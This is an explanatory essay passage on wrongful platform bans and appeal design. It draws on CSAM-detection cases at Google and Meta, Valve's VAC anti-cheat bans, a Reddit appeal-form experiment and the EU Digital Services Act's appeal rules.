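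Innocent users can open new accounts too, but they usually can't replace an account as easily as a violator can. A student's account may contain months of research notes, while a spammer's is disposable. Honest users may also hesitate to return under another name for fear of looking like ban evaders. If replacing an account were equally easy for both groups, the benefit of correcting a mistaken ban would shrink by the same proportion and the comparison would not change.

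Identity checks can make a final ban protect much better against violators, but also do more harm when the ban is a mistake. Some Claude users have had to upload an identity document and scan their face. If a company bans the person behind the document instead of just the account, a violator can't return without somebody else's papers. An innocent person can't start again either, so a mistake could keep them out for good.

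## Bans for suspected child sexual abuse at Google and Meta

The case for an immediate and final ban is strongest for sharing images of child sexual abuse. The images record a crime against a child, and someone who makes or collects them may be abusing a child now, so a company that suspects this has good reason to close the account before it hears from the owner. But Google closed two accounts over photos that fathers had taken for a doctor, and Meta has apologized to users it wrongly accused of child exploitation.

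AI companies look for the same material. Anthropic checks images that users upload to Claude and reports child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for such reports. It sent 15,079 reports from January to June 2026. Of these, 12,614 (84%) came from matching uploads against known images and 2,018 (13%) from a classifier that looks for new ones. Another 193 concerned other conduct, such as grooming. Anthropic doesn't explain the remaining 254.

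### How matching and classifiers go wrong

Microsoft released PhotoDNA, the first widely used matching tool, in 2009, according to The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022). It converts each image into a code, called a *hash*, and compares it with the hashes of images that people have already identified as abuse. PhotoDNA can still recognize a resized copy because small edits change its hashes only a little, whereas an ordinary file hash changes completely if someone alters one pixel. Allowing larger differences between hashes catches more altered copies but makes it more likely that two different photos will match.

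Matching can't find an image that nobody has reported before. In 2018 Google developed a classifier to find such images, which it trained on known ones and later shared with other companies. Susan Jasper, who ran Google's trust and safety operations, said that about 90% of the images the company reported were already known. The new ones are especially important because finding them quickly can protect children from further abuse, as Jasper (2022) pointed out in *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material*.

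Abusive photos are so rare that most of the photos a classifier flags can be innocent, even if it flags very few of the innocent photos it checks. Suppose it checks 100 million photos, of which 1,000 show abuse. If it catches 90% of the abusive ones and wrongly flags one innocent photo in 100,000, it flags 900 abusive photos and about 1,000 innocent ones. Google therefore has a specialist confirm each new image before reporting it.

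Matching starts from an image that someone has already judged, so its mistakes come mainly from wrong database entries or from settings that let images match too loosely. Google says it checks every hash it receives before using it. A match still doesn't prove that a file is CSAM. EFF, a digital civil liberties group, reported that LinkedIn flagged 75 accounts to European authorities in the second half of 2021 because of matched files, but human reviewers confirmed CSAM in only 31 cases. This is a small sample from one company.

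Errors from the two methods also need different corrections. A wrong hash affects everyone who has the same picture, so a single audit or successful appeal can expose the error and clear them all. A classifier makes separate mistakes on different images, and the evidence of an innocent explanation is often outside the image, such as a doctor's message that only the user can supply.

Either method can also correctly identify an illegal image but misjudge the person who uploaded it. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* describes how Mark Russo, an app developer, uploaded a widely used set of AI training data to Google Drive without knowing that it contained CSAM. Google banned him, and he couldn't get into his accounts for months, although he had reported the dataset to a child safety organization. EFF cites a Facebook study of 150 reported accounts, which found that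 75% had shared images without malicious intent, for example out of outrage or as a bad joke. Sharing an image out of outrage still spreads it, so a company can reasonably delete it and penalize the user, but that user is less dangerous than a collector.

With chatbots, the offending text may come from someone other than the account holder. In jungwuk's *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)*, a developer claimed that OpenAI had banned an account connected to a Minecraft game server, probably because a player's message had passed through it for translation. The developer had earlier blamed the instructions for a moderation bot, so a reviewer might have doubted the new explanation. But the developer offered timestamped server logs, which OpenAI could have compared with the flagged request. OpenAI rejected the appeal and, according to the developer, refused to consider another.

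### The father in San Francisco

In February 2021 a San Francisco father, whom The New York Times identified only as Mark, noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen. A nurse asked the family to send photos before a video appointment. Mark took them on his Android phone, which automatically copied them to Google's servers, where a classifier flagged them. Under Google's procedure, a human moderator would have confirmed that the photos met the federal definition of child sexual abuse material. Google disabled Mark's account two days after he took the photos.

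He lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photos. Google also provided his phone plan, so he lost his number and couldn't receive the security codes for his accounts at other companies. He appealed and explained the infection, but a few days later Google refused to restore the account, without further explanation.

The San Francisco police had meanwhile served a search warrant on Google for everything in the account. The investigator concluded that "no crime occurred" but couldn't reach Mark, whose phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark learned of the investigation from a letter in December, ten months after the ban. He sent Google the police report with a second appeal, and Google refused again.

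Google later gave the newspaper two reasons. Its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photos, and they had found a video from six months earlier of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark didn't remember the video but thought it probably showed his wife and son one morning. The police had also asked for the videos in the account, so they had probably seen this one when they decided there was no crime. Google had given Mark no chance to explain the video during his appeals.

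A second father, Cassio, had almost the same experience in Houston a day later. The police quickly cleared him after he showed a detective his messages with the pediatrician, but Google kept his account closed too and stood by both decisions. Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google’s Account Locking Practices* later reported, citing the journalist who broke the story, that neither father ever recovered his account. One retrieved some of the data Google had given to the police.

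These mistakes happened even though people were involved. A second reviewer who looks at the same photo and applies the same definition will probably reach the same answer, a problem of shared misreading that Agarwal and colleagues describe. The fathers' appeals contained new evidence about why the photos were taken, and correcting the mistake required a reviewer who would consider that evidence and had the authority to act on it.

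### What Google changed

In October 2022 Jasper promised more detailed reasons for suspensions and said users would be able to submit documents from professionals or the police. Google did start giving reasons. When it locked Jennifer Watkins, an Australian medical worker, out of her accounts in September 2023, it cited child exploitation. One of her seven-year-old sons had filmed his bottom on a dare and uploaded the video to YouTube.

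Watkins explained this in her appeal, but Google rejected it and several more. A day after a New York Times reporter asked about the case, Google restored the account and said it understood that nobody had uploaded the video maliciously, according to the article as republished by the NZ Herald. Watkins had been able to make the same point because she knew what she was accused of, but it made no difference until a journalist repeated it. *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images* (2023) recounts that a mother in Colorado waited four months after a similar upload by her nine-year-old, and also got her account back only after the newspaper intervened.

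Google now says on its help page that it reviews these appeals up to twice, and that users can add information for the second review. It also says that it may only issue a warning or restrict certain services if a violation is less serious. A warning would have suited Watkins, who had asked why she didn't get one. The page doesn't include how often these appeals succeed, so outsiders can't tell whether reviewers now give more weight to what users send.

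### The bans at Meta

In 2025 tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly banned them from Facebook or Instagram, according to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*. More than 500 contacted the BBC, and many of them said Meta had accused them of child sexual exploitation. A 21-year-old Texan, whom the BBC called Lucia, never learned which post had caused her ban. She wondered whether a system had misjudged her age in a photo of herself and a friend in bikini tops. Meta restored her account about seven hours after the BBC asked about it.

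In May, Meta banned a former teacher from London whom the BBC called Ryan. He spent a month appealing, and the BBC understood that a human moderator checked the case in June and upheld the ban. At the end of July, Instagram restored his account and apologized for its mistake. Hours after the BBC sent Meta questions about him, he lost both his Instagram and Facebook accounts. Meta restored his Facebook account two days later, but not his Instagram account. He feared the police would come to his door.

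Other users lost income after Meta accused them of violating its child exploitation policy. Felicia Chalikias, who ran a spray-tanning business in Canada, told CTV News that her client base had halved after Meta banned her. She said no child had ever appeared on her accounts. CTV News also reported that Talon Doak, a DJ in Calgary accused under the same policy, was still waiting for an answer to his appeal after about 130 days.

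Nobody outside Meta knows how many of these bans were mistakes. A petition against them had more than 36,000 signatures at the time of the BBC's report and more than 60,000 by July 2026, but the signatures don't prove that Meta was wrong. Meta acknowledged an error that affected Facebook Groups in June 2025 and denied a wider problem. The Wire (2026) reported in July that Meta said it had removed 36 million pieces of content exploiting children, along with 4 million accounts, over the previous year. If 1% of those account removals were mistakes, 40,000 accounts would be affected.

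Meta also misses real abuse, so its wrongful bans are not simply a side effect of catching every case. The Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Ran Hundreds of Paid Ads with Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* (2026) found more than 300 such ads on Facebook and Instagram in 2026.

#### Automated appeals

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would give AI a larger role in deciding which accounts break its rules and in handling appeals. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company later laid off thousands of staff, including people who had done this work. Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth group in New York, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers seized them. She sent identity documents and wrote to Meta employees, but recovered the accounts only when The New York Times intervened.

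Meta allows some users only one appeal. Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business on Facebook and Instagram, appealed a ban for alleged fraud and lost. Meta told her, "You cannot request another review of this decision." *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026) summarizes reports by The Canadian Press and CBC of a similar case in September 2026. Meta closed an appeal by Jasmine Ault of Toronto within minutes, ruled out another, and never told her which rule her Facebook account had broken. She paid for a subscription, hoping to reach a person, but got another chatbot. Neither woman is known to have been accused of child exploitation, but someone who was could lose just as much from this kind of appeal.

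Meta says its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. A spokesman said older tools had banned the five accounts The New York Times asked about. Even if the comparison is fair, it doesn't show that AI can correct its own mistakes on appeal. Suppose 100 people appeal wrongful bans by an AI system. An independent reviewer who catches 80% of the errors would leave 20 people banned. If the same system examines the same evidence again, it may leave all 100 banned.

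In June 2026, the Oversight Board issued its first decision on an account ban, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*. Meta had permanently closed an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers after the account posted images of a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. The Board agreed with the ban but criticized how Meta handles bans in general. Many of the more than 750 public comments on the case came from people who said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child exploitation material.

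The Oversight Board wrote that an appeal is not effective if it runs the decision through "the same automated process, expecting different results with the same inputs." It wanted users to be able to explain themselves in writing and asked companies to prioritize human review in borderline cases. It said this mattered most for "one and done" violations, where a single offense can end an account. One user had complained in the Board's *Public Comments Portal* that Meta's appeal consisted of a button, with nowhere to write a reply.

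The decision did not help the people who had commented. Meta had referred the case itself, and the Board issued principles instead of formal recommendations. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, Board member Michael McConnell acknowledged that the Board still has no mandate to hear users' appeals against bans. Other outside reviewers often lack the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body that hears complaints from European users, says in its *Transparency Report May 2026* (2026) that platforms fail to provide the content in "the vast majority" of account suspension cases.

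### Why companies tell the banned user so little

US law requires a company that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible. Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*, a large company that knowingly fails to report it can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and $1 million after that. Another provision limits a company's liability for reporting and preserving the material. A company therefore risks much more by failing to report a real offender than by reporting an innocent parent.

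The company must also preserve what it reported for a year, which Congress increased from 90 days in 2024. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A*, the company must keep the files secure and limit who can see them, and law enforcement must generally keep the details of reports confidential. The company does not have to scan everything its users upload.

A detailed explanation of which file a company found, and how, could also warn an offender, who could then wipe their devices, alert the people they trade with, or pressure a child to stay silent. Jasper cited the risk of interfering with police investigations as a reason to limit what Google tells users.

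The ban already warns most offenders, though. Google told Mark that he might have broken the law and linked to a list of reasons that included child sexual abuse, and it told Watkins outright that this was the reason. Once a company has closed an account and named the category, it can withhold only the remaining details, such as the particular file, the detection method and whether there is a police case. These are worth protecting during an investigation, but much less so after the police have closed it and written to the suspect.

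None of this clearly justifies refusing human review. The duty to report doesn't stop a company from later finding it made a mistake, and the duty to preserve evidence keeps the disputed material available to check. A reviewer can read the user's statement, examine the file and tell the user only whether the ban stands. If the police need more time, the company can postpone the decision and keep the ban in force. It can also accept documents without asking the user questions that might reveal the investigation.

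Companies should wait long enough for the police to finish before deleting an account. Mark received his clearance after ten months. If a company deletes the rest of the account sooner, it can't restore it, even if a reviewer later agrees with the user. Keeping the whole account for a year, as with the reported files, would solve this but somewhat reduce the user's privacy.

### The case against a second review

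The strongest argument against human review is that it can harm both the reviewers and the children, since every appeal may mean that another person sees a child being abused. Google provides counseling for its reviewers, but that doesn't remove the harm. Reviewers' time is also scarce. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Thousands of images and videos of child sexual abuse* reports that mistaken reports from the public used up more than four years' worth of analyst time in a single year, time that analysts could have spent getting illegal images taken down. Groundless appeals would take up skilled staff in the same way.

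Wrongly reinstating an account could also give an abuser back their contacts, including children. Parents can be abusers too, and an abusive parent could easily claim that a photo was for a doctor. Even innocent photos can be dangerous, because pedophiles collect and share them, according to Dave Willner, who has worked on safety at several technology companies and spoke to The New York Times.

Suppose 1,000 people appeal such bans and 50 of them are innocent. If reviewers reinstate 80% of the innocent people and 0.5% of the offenders, 40 innocent people and about five offenders get their accounts back. By the earlier inequality, these appeals do more harm than good if reinstating an offender causes more than about eight times as much harm as correcting a mistake prevents. When the harm is the abuse of a child, the ratio could easily be higher than eight.

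This is a good argument against lenient review, but a company can set a stricter test. It could require evidence that is hard to fake, such as a police finding that no crime occurred, which a reviewer can confirm by phoning the department. If this route restored only 20 of the 50 innocent people but wrongly reinstated one offender in 5,000, the break-even ratio would rise from about eight to about 105. The company would have to distinguish a finding of no crime from a case the police dropped for lack of evidence. Innocent people whom the police never investigated would need some other proof, such as medical records.

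Checking documents also exposes reviewers to fewer images. A reviewer can confirm a police report without looking at Mark's photos again. In a case like Rodney's, the reviewer can start with the login records. When a user disputes a match, the company can check whether the database entry is correct before anyone opens the user's file.

The workload looks manageable too. If all 2,018 of Anthropic's classifier reports led to appeals and each took half an hour to review, the reviews would take about 1,000 hours, roughly one full-time job for six months. At Anthropic's recent rate of 3.5 appeals per 100 bans, Meta's 4 million removals would produce 140,000 appeals and occupy about 35 people for a year. People accused of child abuse may appeal more often than that, but even if all 4 million did, Meta would need about 1,000 reviewers.

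Wrongly restoring an account also does limited harm because it doesn't withdraw the report to NCMEC. The police can still investigate, although they don't pursue every report. A company that is still unsure can restore only part of the account. Google could have let Mark move his phone number to another carrier without restoring his email or photos, so that he could receive his security codes and the investigator's call.

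## Valve's final bans and Reddit's slower appeals

Google and Meta accept appeals from people they ban. Valve, which runs the online game store Steam and makes the shooter *Counter-Strike*, accepts none against bans from its anti-cheat system, VAC. A cheater who gets back into a game does far less harm than a child abuser who gets back an account, so Valve needs a different justification. It mainly worries that cheat makers would learn from its replies to appeals. The volunteer moderators of a large Reddit community also had trouble with people misusing appeals, but they kept the process and made it take effort.

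### Why Valve takes no appeals

VAC first appeared in 2002 and now protects more than 100 games. It checks a player's computer during a game against a database of known cheats, much as Google checks photos against known abuse images. According to Steam Support's *I've been VAC banned*, the resulting bans are "permanent, non-negotiable, and cannot be removed by Steam Support". Valve promises to remove a ban automatically if an investigation finds it was a mistake, but players have no right to an investigation.

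Valve also refuses to name the cheat it detected. It keeps detailed records of each ban but argues that releasing them "would only benefit cheat developers". The ban stays even if someone else was using the account, because Valve holds owners responsible for their account's security.

Valve also delays bans on purpose. *Goals and methodology*, a copy of Valve's guide for game developers, explains that VAC marks a cheater's account and enforces the ban a few days later, so that cheat makers can't easily tell whether VAC has detected their product. If bans were instant, a cheat maker could try each new version on a fresh account and learn within minutes whether VAC detected it. The delay makes each test take days, and customers keep using the detected version in the meantime. Valve also bans accounts in large groups, which makes it harder to connect a ban with a particular change. Tom's Hardware's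 *Valve Bans Nearly 100,000 Cheaters Over Two Days* describes one such wave.

Even with these precautions, a detection method may not stay secret for long. In 2014 Valve's president, Gabe Newell, described a check for traces of the servers that some paid cheats contacted. The check caught 570 cheaters, but cheat makers found a way around it after 13 days, according to Techdirt's *Valve*. The delay also lets known cheaters spoil more games. In *Counter-Strike 2*, Valve now accepts some loss of secrecy to stop them sooner. A newer system, VAC Live, cancels a match when it detects a cheater, according to Valve Developer Community's *Valve Anti-Cheat*.

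Secrecy is a good reason to withhold the name of the detected file, but a weaker reason to refuse review. A cheat maker whose appeal was rejected weeks later without explanation would learn little that the ban hadn't already revealed.

### What a banned player loses

A banned player can't join protected servers for that game or, in some cases, for related games. The ban also appears publicly on the player's profile, according to Steamworks, Valve's documentation for developers. The player can't move games or items to another account, or send items to anyone else. This can be expensive in *Counter-Strike 2*, where players trade decorative weapon designs called skins. Club386's *Valve just banned nearly a million Counter-Strike 2 bots* puts the market value of all these skins at more than $8 billion.

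A banned player keeps the rest of the account, including single-player games and multiplayer on unprotected servers, and can still buy new games. They can also open another account and buy the game again, which limits the harm of a mistaken ban but also lets cheaters return.

Some people lose access even though Valve doesn't think they cheated. In some games, a ban also covers every account that shared the cheater's phone number at the time. If someone cheats in a game borrowed through Steam's family sharing, Valve may also ban the game's owner.

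When wrongful bans and wrongful reinstatements both do modest harm, the case for refusing appeals depends heavily on how many of the people appealing are innocent. Suppose that 100,000 cheaters and 10 innocent players appeal, and that reviewers reinstate 80% of the innocent players and one cheater in 1,000. They reinstate eight innocent players and 100 cheaters. If 1,000 innocent players appeal instead of 10, reviewers reinstate 800 of them and the same 100 cheaters. Valve's policy makes sense in the first case but much less in the second, and outsiders need VAC's error rate to tell which is closer to the truth.

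### Mistakes that Valve reversed in bulk

In Steam Support's *Valve Anti-Cheat (VAC) System*, Valve says that VAC "reliably detects cheats" and that updated video card drivers won't trigger a ban, but both statements have had exceptions.

In July 2010 Valve admitted that VAC had mistakenly banned about 12,000 players of *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* over two weeks. In his apology, which Rock Paper Shotgun's *Valve Apologise For VAC Goof* reproduces, Newell explained that VAC had compared a program file on the player's disk with the copy in memory. The two didn't match because Steam had been updating the game on the disk. Valve lifted the bans and, as Engadget (2010) reported, offered the players a free copy of another game, plus one to give away.

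The error with video drivers came in October 2023. AMD, a chipmaker, had released a driver with Anti-Lag+, a feature that makes games respond faster to the player. It worked by redirecting functions in the game's code, which VAC treated as tampering. Geeks3D's *AMD Radeon Software Adrenalin 23.10.1 Released* (2023) included Valve's warning by October 14. Valve told players not to turn the feature on and promised to identify and unban those affected once AMD shipped an update. AMD removed the feature in its next driver, and Valve began reversing the bans on October 19, according to TechSpot. Some players therefore waited at least five days for a correction Valve had already promised. VideoGamer reported complaints that bans persisted after the reversals began.

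Two months later, an update to *Counter-Strike 2* mistakenly triggered *game bans*, a separate penalty for cheating and other manipulation. Steam Support's *CS2* describes these bans as permanent too, and Valve doesn't disclose the reason for them. Valve admitted that the update was at fault and said that "ban rollbacks are in progress", according to Game8. PCGamesN's *New Counter-Strike 2 update accidentally VAC bans people* reported that some reinstated players then complained of a "red" trust rating. Players with this rating are matched with others whom Valve has usually penalized several times, so lifting the ban may not have undone all of its effects.

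Valve corrected further mistakes on December 8, 2025, and January 22, 2026, referring both times in its update notes to a "small number" of users. One of the designers of a new *Counter-Strike 2* map complained in January that VAC had banned him during a match on that map, according to PCGamesN's *Sizable VAC ban wave hits supposedly innocent CS2 players* (2026).

### What made the reversals possible

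Valve could correct these bans without reviewing individual appeals because each group of mistakes had a shared technical cause. It could presumably trace that cause through its ban records, as OpenAI seems to have done after its mass suspension in June 2026.

But players helped expose the faults. Many of those banned in 2010 publicized their cases, according to Alexander's *Valve Addresses 12,000 Erroneous MW2 Steam Bans* (2010). A Destructoid writer was skeptical after a couple of complaints and regretted it about 500 emails later (*Valve unbans Modern Warfare 2 players, gives gifts*). In December 2025 a Reddit post showed that players could reproduce a false ban with a particular game command, probably when the game lagged. The professional player Ben Wetrich, banned on December 5, regained access about a day after Valve's fix, according to Dust2.us' *HAMBOOGA unbanned after Valve addresses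 false bans in update*.

These complaints worked as an informal group appeal because many people had the same problem at about the same time. A single player whose unusual software triggered a false VAC ban would have had nobody to confirm the story, like Destructoid's first few complainants. Valve says its staff regularly investigate claims of false bans, but Steam Support gives no figures on how many turn out to be true. The known reversals therefore show that VAC can wrongly ban many players at once, but give little evidence of how often it makes isolated mistakes.

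A search for technical faults also can't help someone whose account a thief used for cheating, because VAC detected a real cheat. Valve's records may not show who was playing, and Valve has some reason to distrust claims that someone else cheated. A professional *Counter-Strike* player banned during a live stream in 2014 blamed a friend, but admitted the next year that he had used a cheat. Still, some owners must be telling the truth, and Valve's rule excludes evidence that might support them, such as a sudden login from a new country, however strong it is.

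### The Reddit experiment

Reddit leaves much of its moderation to volunteers, who run separate communities and can ban people from them. They banned more than 4.9 million users in 2021. Reddit requires them to let banned users appeal.

Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) interviewed moderators for *AppealMod* and found that an appeal took far less effort to write than to review. A user could send one sentence, but the moderator then had to read the user's posting history, ask questions and wait for replies, some of which were abusive. The moderators didn't want software to decide appeals because they expected it to reject genuine ones. They also wanted to keep talking to users, since a conversation sometimes revealed that the moderator had missed a joke.

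The researchers built a bot that asked users for more information before a moderator saw the appeal. They tested it from April to August 2022 in r/pics, a photo-sharing community with more than 29 million members. A permanently banned user's first message to the moderators counted as an appeal, and the software randomly assigned the user to the ordinary process or the bot. Users didn't know about the experiment. The moderators consented on their behalf, with the approval of the university's ethics board.

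The bot sent its group a link to a web form and hid their messages from the moderators until they completed it. The form asked users to copy the reason for the ban, restate the rule in their own words, describe what led to their behavior, and explain whether they would act differently in future. They also had to pick which of five sample comments the community would allow. The researchers added the copying task after a pilot in which 11 of the 34 people who finished the form said they didn't know why they had been banned. Half of those who completed the final version took less than five minutes.

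| | Ordinary appeal | Appeal with the form |
|---|---|---|
| Users who appealed | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals moderators answered | 263 | 105 |
| Toxic appeals moderators saw | 58 | 5 |
| Appeals moderators granted | 48 | 42 |

About 70% of the users who received the form gave up. Moderators therefore had far fewer appeals to read and answered 60% fewer, but granted almost as many. They replied to 80% of the appeals they saw, compared with 60% without the form. The conversations that followed were about as long in both groups. The moderators wanted to use the form for all appeals, but the researchers had no plan yet for maintaining it.

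### Whether the form deterred sincere users

The researchers concluded that the people who gave up were insincere or abusive, but their evidence supports a weaker claim. An automated tool rated the first messages of 57 users in the form group as toxic, and only five of those users finished. But 259 of the 385 users whose messages weren't rated toxic also gave up.

To find out whether the users who dropped out had weak cases, Atreja and colleagues trained a statistical model on 6,543 earlier appeals to predict from the first message whether moderators would grant an appeal. A rise of ten percentage points in the predicted chance of success increased the odds of completing the form by 40%. By the same estimates, a user with almost no chance of success would finish about 26% of the time, and a user with an even chance about 66%. About a third of the users with an even chance would therefore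 still have dropped out.

Moderators granted 11.0% of appeals in the ordinary group and 9.5% in the form group, a difference that could easily be chance. But the groups were small, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.5 points in the form's favor to about 5.5 points against it. The form may therefore have prevented no successful appeals, or as many as half of them.

Moderators favored people who apologized, explained themselves and understood the rules. Looking for sincerity makes sense when deciding whether to give a rule-breaker another chance, but someone who did nothing wrong has nothing to regret. If a moderator misread a joke, asking how the user will behave in future invites a false confession. A company reviewing mistaken bans would do better to ask what it got wrong and what evidence would prove it.

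Results may also differ where users have more at stake. People banned from r/pics could still look at its photos, and the researchers expected more users to complete the form if a ban shut them out entirely. Someone who has lost years of email would probably spend five minutes on a form, and so would a criminal who needs the account. A form might therefore save a company like Google less work than it saved the moderators.

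### When AI writes the appeal

The experiment ended three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The researchers had chosen open-ended questions because regret is harder to fake in writing than by ticking a box. A chatbot can now write a thoughtful apology in seconds, restate the broken rule and probably identify the acceptable comments. One moderator had worried that people would learn what an automated process checked for and prepare their responses. AI makes this easy even for someone who has never seen the form.

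If nearly everyone completes the form, it stops reducing the moderators' work and could lead to worse decisions. Moderators in the experiment granted 32% of the appeals that came with a completed form. If all 442 users had sent convincing answers and moderators had kept granting 32%, they would have reinstated about 142 people instead of 42. Careful moderators would notice the change and become stricter, but then honest users with similar-sounding answers would lose their appeals more often.

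AI can help honest users too. The form was only in English, and the researchers warned that non-native speakers might have found it harder to complete. A chatbot can translate the questions and help a frightened, confused user explain clearly what happened. A company that rejected every appeal that looked AI-written would hurt some of the people who most need help.

A few obstacles remain. Some people won't bother to ask a chatbot, and someone who only wants to insult a moderator gains nothing from a polite form. A company can also ask for evidence that is hard to invent after the ban, such as the job postings the recruiter offered OpenAI. The Reddit moderators already did this when they looked for accounts with years of ordinary activity. Whether the evidence is true then matters more than how much effort it took to produce, and a chatbot can't change what a public website showed before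 the ban.

### Abuse by insiders

People can abuse appeals through insider access as well as persuasive lies. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2022 that Meta had fired or disciplined more than two dozen employees and contractors over about a year. Meta accused them of improperly taking over users' accounts, in some cases allegedly for bribes. Some had access to an internal tool for helping locked-out users.

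For someone who can pay a corrupt reviewer, the chance of wrongful reinstatement (f in the earlier inequality) is close to one, and better training for honest reviewers wouldn't reduce it. An insider who can reset logins can also give an innocent person's account to a thief.

Steam's support staff can't lift VAC bans, so criminals have no reason to bribe or deceive them for that purpose. They would have to target the smaller group of people who can change ban records. Valve's explanation of its policy doesn't mention this advantage. OpenAI gets similar protection by not letting its support staff bypass the stricter login settings for its cybersecurity program.

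But closing official appeals can also create demand for corrupt ones. A shop owner who has lost an income and received an automatic rejection may be willing to pay a stranger who claims to know somebody at Meta. Some of these strangers are presumably swindlers. A working appeals process would remove this temptation for innocent users, but not for violators.

### Making appeals harder to abuse

Both Valve's ban and Reddit's form reduce the number of appeals a person has to read. A company can also limit how often people appeal, ask who they are, charge them, make them wait, or have a second reviewer check the decision.

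Limiting repeat appeals is easy to justify when the user has no new evidence. In the earlier example with 10,000 appeals, the first round was worthwhile as long as a wrongful reinstatement did less than 4.4 times as much harm as a correction prevented. If everyone who lost the first appeal tried again and a new reviewer were equally accurate, the second round would correct another 160 mistakes but reinstate about 176 more violators, lowering that threshold to about 0.9. New evidence can separate the innocent from the guilty better than another reading of the same file, so a company could allow one ordinary appeal and reopen the case only for something like the San Francisco father's police report.

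Such a limit works only if people can't open a new account under another name. Proof of identity lets a company count appeals by person instead of by account. It also helps the owner of a hijacked account, since the thief will usually find it harder to prove ownership. But it doesn't show that the owner obeyed the rules, and people must give sensitive documents to a company that may have just treated them unfairly.

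Fees deter people who appeal in bulk. At $5 per appeal, a spammer with 1,000 banned accounts would have to pay $5,000, while an honest user would pay $5 once. Atreja and colleagues cite the online community MetaFilter, which has charged new members $5 and made them wait before posting, as an example of a barrier that members who suited the community accepted. But $5 won't stop someone trying to recover a *Counter-Strike* account with skins worth thousands of dollars, and a fee high enough to stop them would exclude poorer users. Refunding the fee to everyone who wins would at least prevent the company from profiting from its own mistakes.

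Delay is a less precise tool. Reddit moderators can mute a banned user for up to 28 days, which gives the moderators a rest from abuse but also silences users with a real explanation. Delay is more useful after the review than before it. If a company sent its answers in weekly batches, people probing its detection system would learn more slowly, and the company could still answer urgent cases first.

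A second reviewer helps most against mistakes and bribery. The company needs one only when the first reviewer wants to reinstate somebody, which happens in 980 of the example's 10,000 cases and adds about 10% more work. If the second reviewer is equally accurate and judges independently, the two together correct 640 mistakes and wrongly reinstate about four violators. Appeals then remain worthwhile even if a wrongful reinstatement does nearly 180 times as much harm as a correction prevents. However, 160 innocent people who convinced the first reviewer stay banned.

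Two reviewers who see the same forged letter may both believe it, so the second should verify the evidence separately. The company can make bribery harder by assigning the second reviewer at random and keeping the first from learning who it is. A banned user would then have to bribe two people without knowing in advance whom to pay.

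## The European law that requires appeals

Valve and the r/pics moderators made their own rules on appeals, but the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires many online services to hear them. The Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, lets people contest a platform's decision to remove their posts or close their accounts, even when the accusation is as serious as child sexual abuse. Lawmakers had social networks, marketplaces and search engines in mind, and much of what a chatbot does falls outside the Act.

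### Reasons, review and an outside body

Article 17 requires an explanation because people can't answer an accusation they don't know about. In the final text published by the Council of the EU, this duty covers every *hosting service*, meaning one that stores information for its users at their request. The service must give reasons when it removes or hides a user's content, stops their payments or closes their account because the content was illegal or broke its terms. By the time the restriction begins, the service must tell the user which rule they allegedly broke, the facts it relied on, whether it used automated systems, and how to contest the decision.

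For users' posts, this rules out the kind of secrecy that Anthropic tried with Fable. The Act treats shadow banning, where a platform hides someone's posts without telling them, as a restriction the platform has to explain. The platform's reasons need only be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances," so a company could probably keep its detection method secret. But the reasons must also allow the user to appeal effectively, and the words "Cyber Abuse" alone would probably not be enough.

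Article 20 adds a right to complain to the company itself. It covers only *online platforms*, which are hosting services that also make users' content available to the public. For at least six months after the decision, the user can complain online and free of charge, without citing any law. If the complaint gives sufficient grounds to think the decision was wrong, the platform must reverse it without undue delay.

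Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on complaints, and the platform can't make them "solely on the basis of automated means." OpenAI users say a bot rejected their appeals with no human involvement, which Article 20 would forbid on a platform it covers. But the article doesn't specify how much work the human has to do, so a moderator who spends ten seconds agreeing with the software might satisfy it. It also sets no deadline and lets the platform keep the restriction in place while the user waits.

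Article 21 also lets the user take the dispute to an outside body, with or without complaining to the platform first. A national regulator certifies these bodies, which must be independent of both sides and have relevant expertise. They normally have 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. Users pay nothing or a nominal fee, and a platform that loses pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. A user who loses doesn't have to cover the platform's costs unless they clearly acted in bad faith.

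The platform must cooperate in good faith, but the outside body can't force it to restore anything. A user who wants a binding decision has to go to court, which the Act allows at any stage.

### Exceptions that stop short of closing a category

A platform doesn't have to give reasons for removing "deceptive high-volume commercial content", such as advertising spread by bots or fake accounts. This makes sense, since a spammer with 1,000 accounts would otherwise receive 1,000 explanations. Article 20 has no such exception for complaints, so a small shop mistaken for a spammer can still complain once it notices that its posts are gone.

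Small companies don't have to run a complaint system or deal with outside bodies, but they must still give reasons if they host content. EU law generally counts a company as small if it has fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. The exemption spares these companies the cost of hearing appeals (C in the earlier inequality). It is not based on danger, and a platform loses it if the Commission designates the platform as very large.

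Article 17 doesn't apply when a court or authority orders a company to remove specific illegal content. Complaining to the company would achieve little because it had no choice, but the company must tell the user about the order, the reasons for it and the available remedies. The user can challenge the order with the authority or in court.

Article 23 requires a platform to stop processing complaints from someone who frequently files plainly unfounded ones, but only after a warning and for a reasonable period. The platform must judge each case separately, considering how many complaints were unfounded, what share of the total they made up, how serious the abuse was and, if possible, what the person intended. According to the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, a complaint is plainly unfounded if a layperson could see without any analysis that it has no basis.

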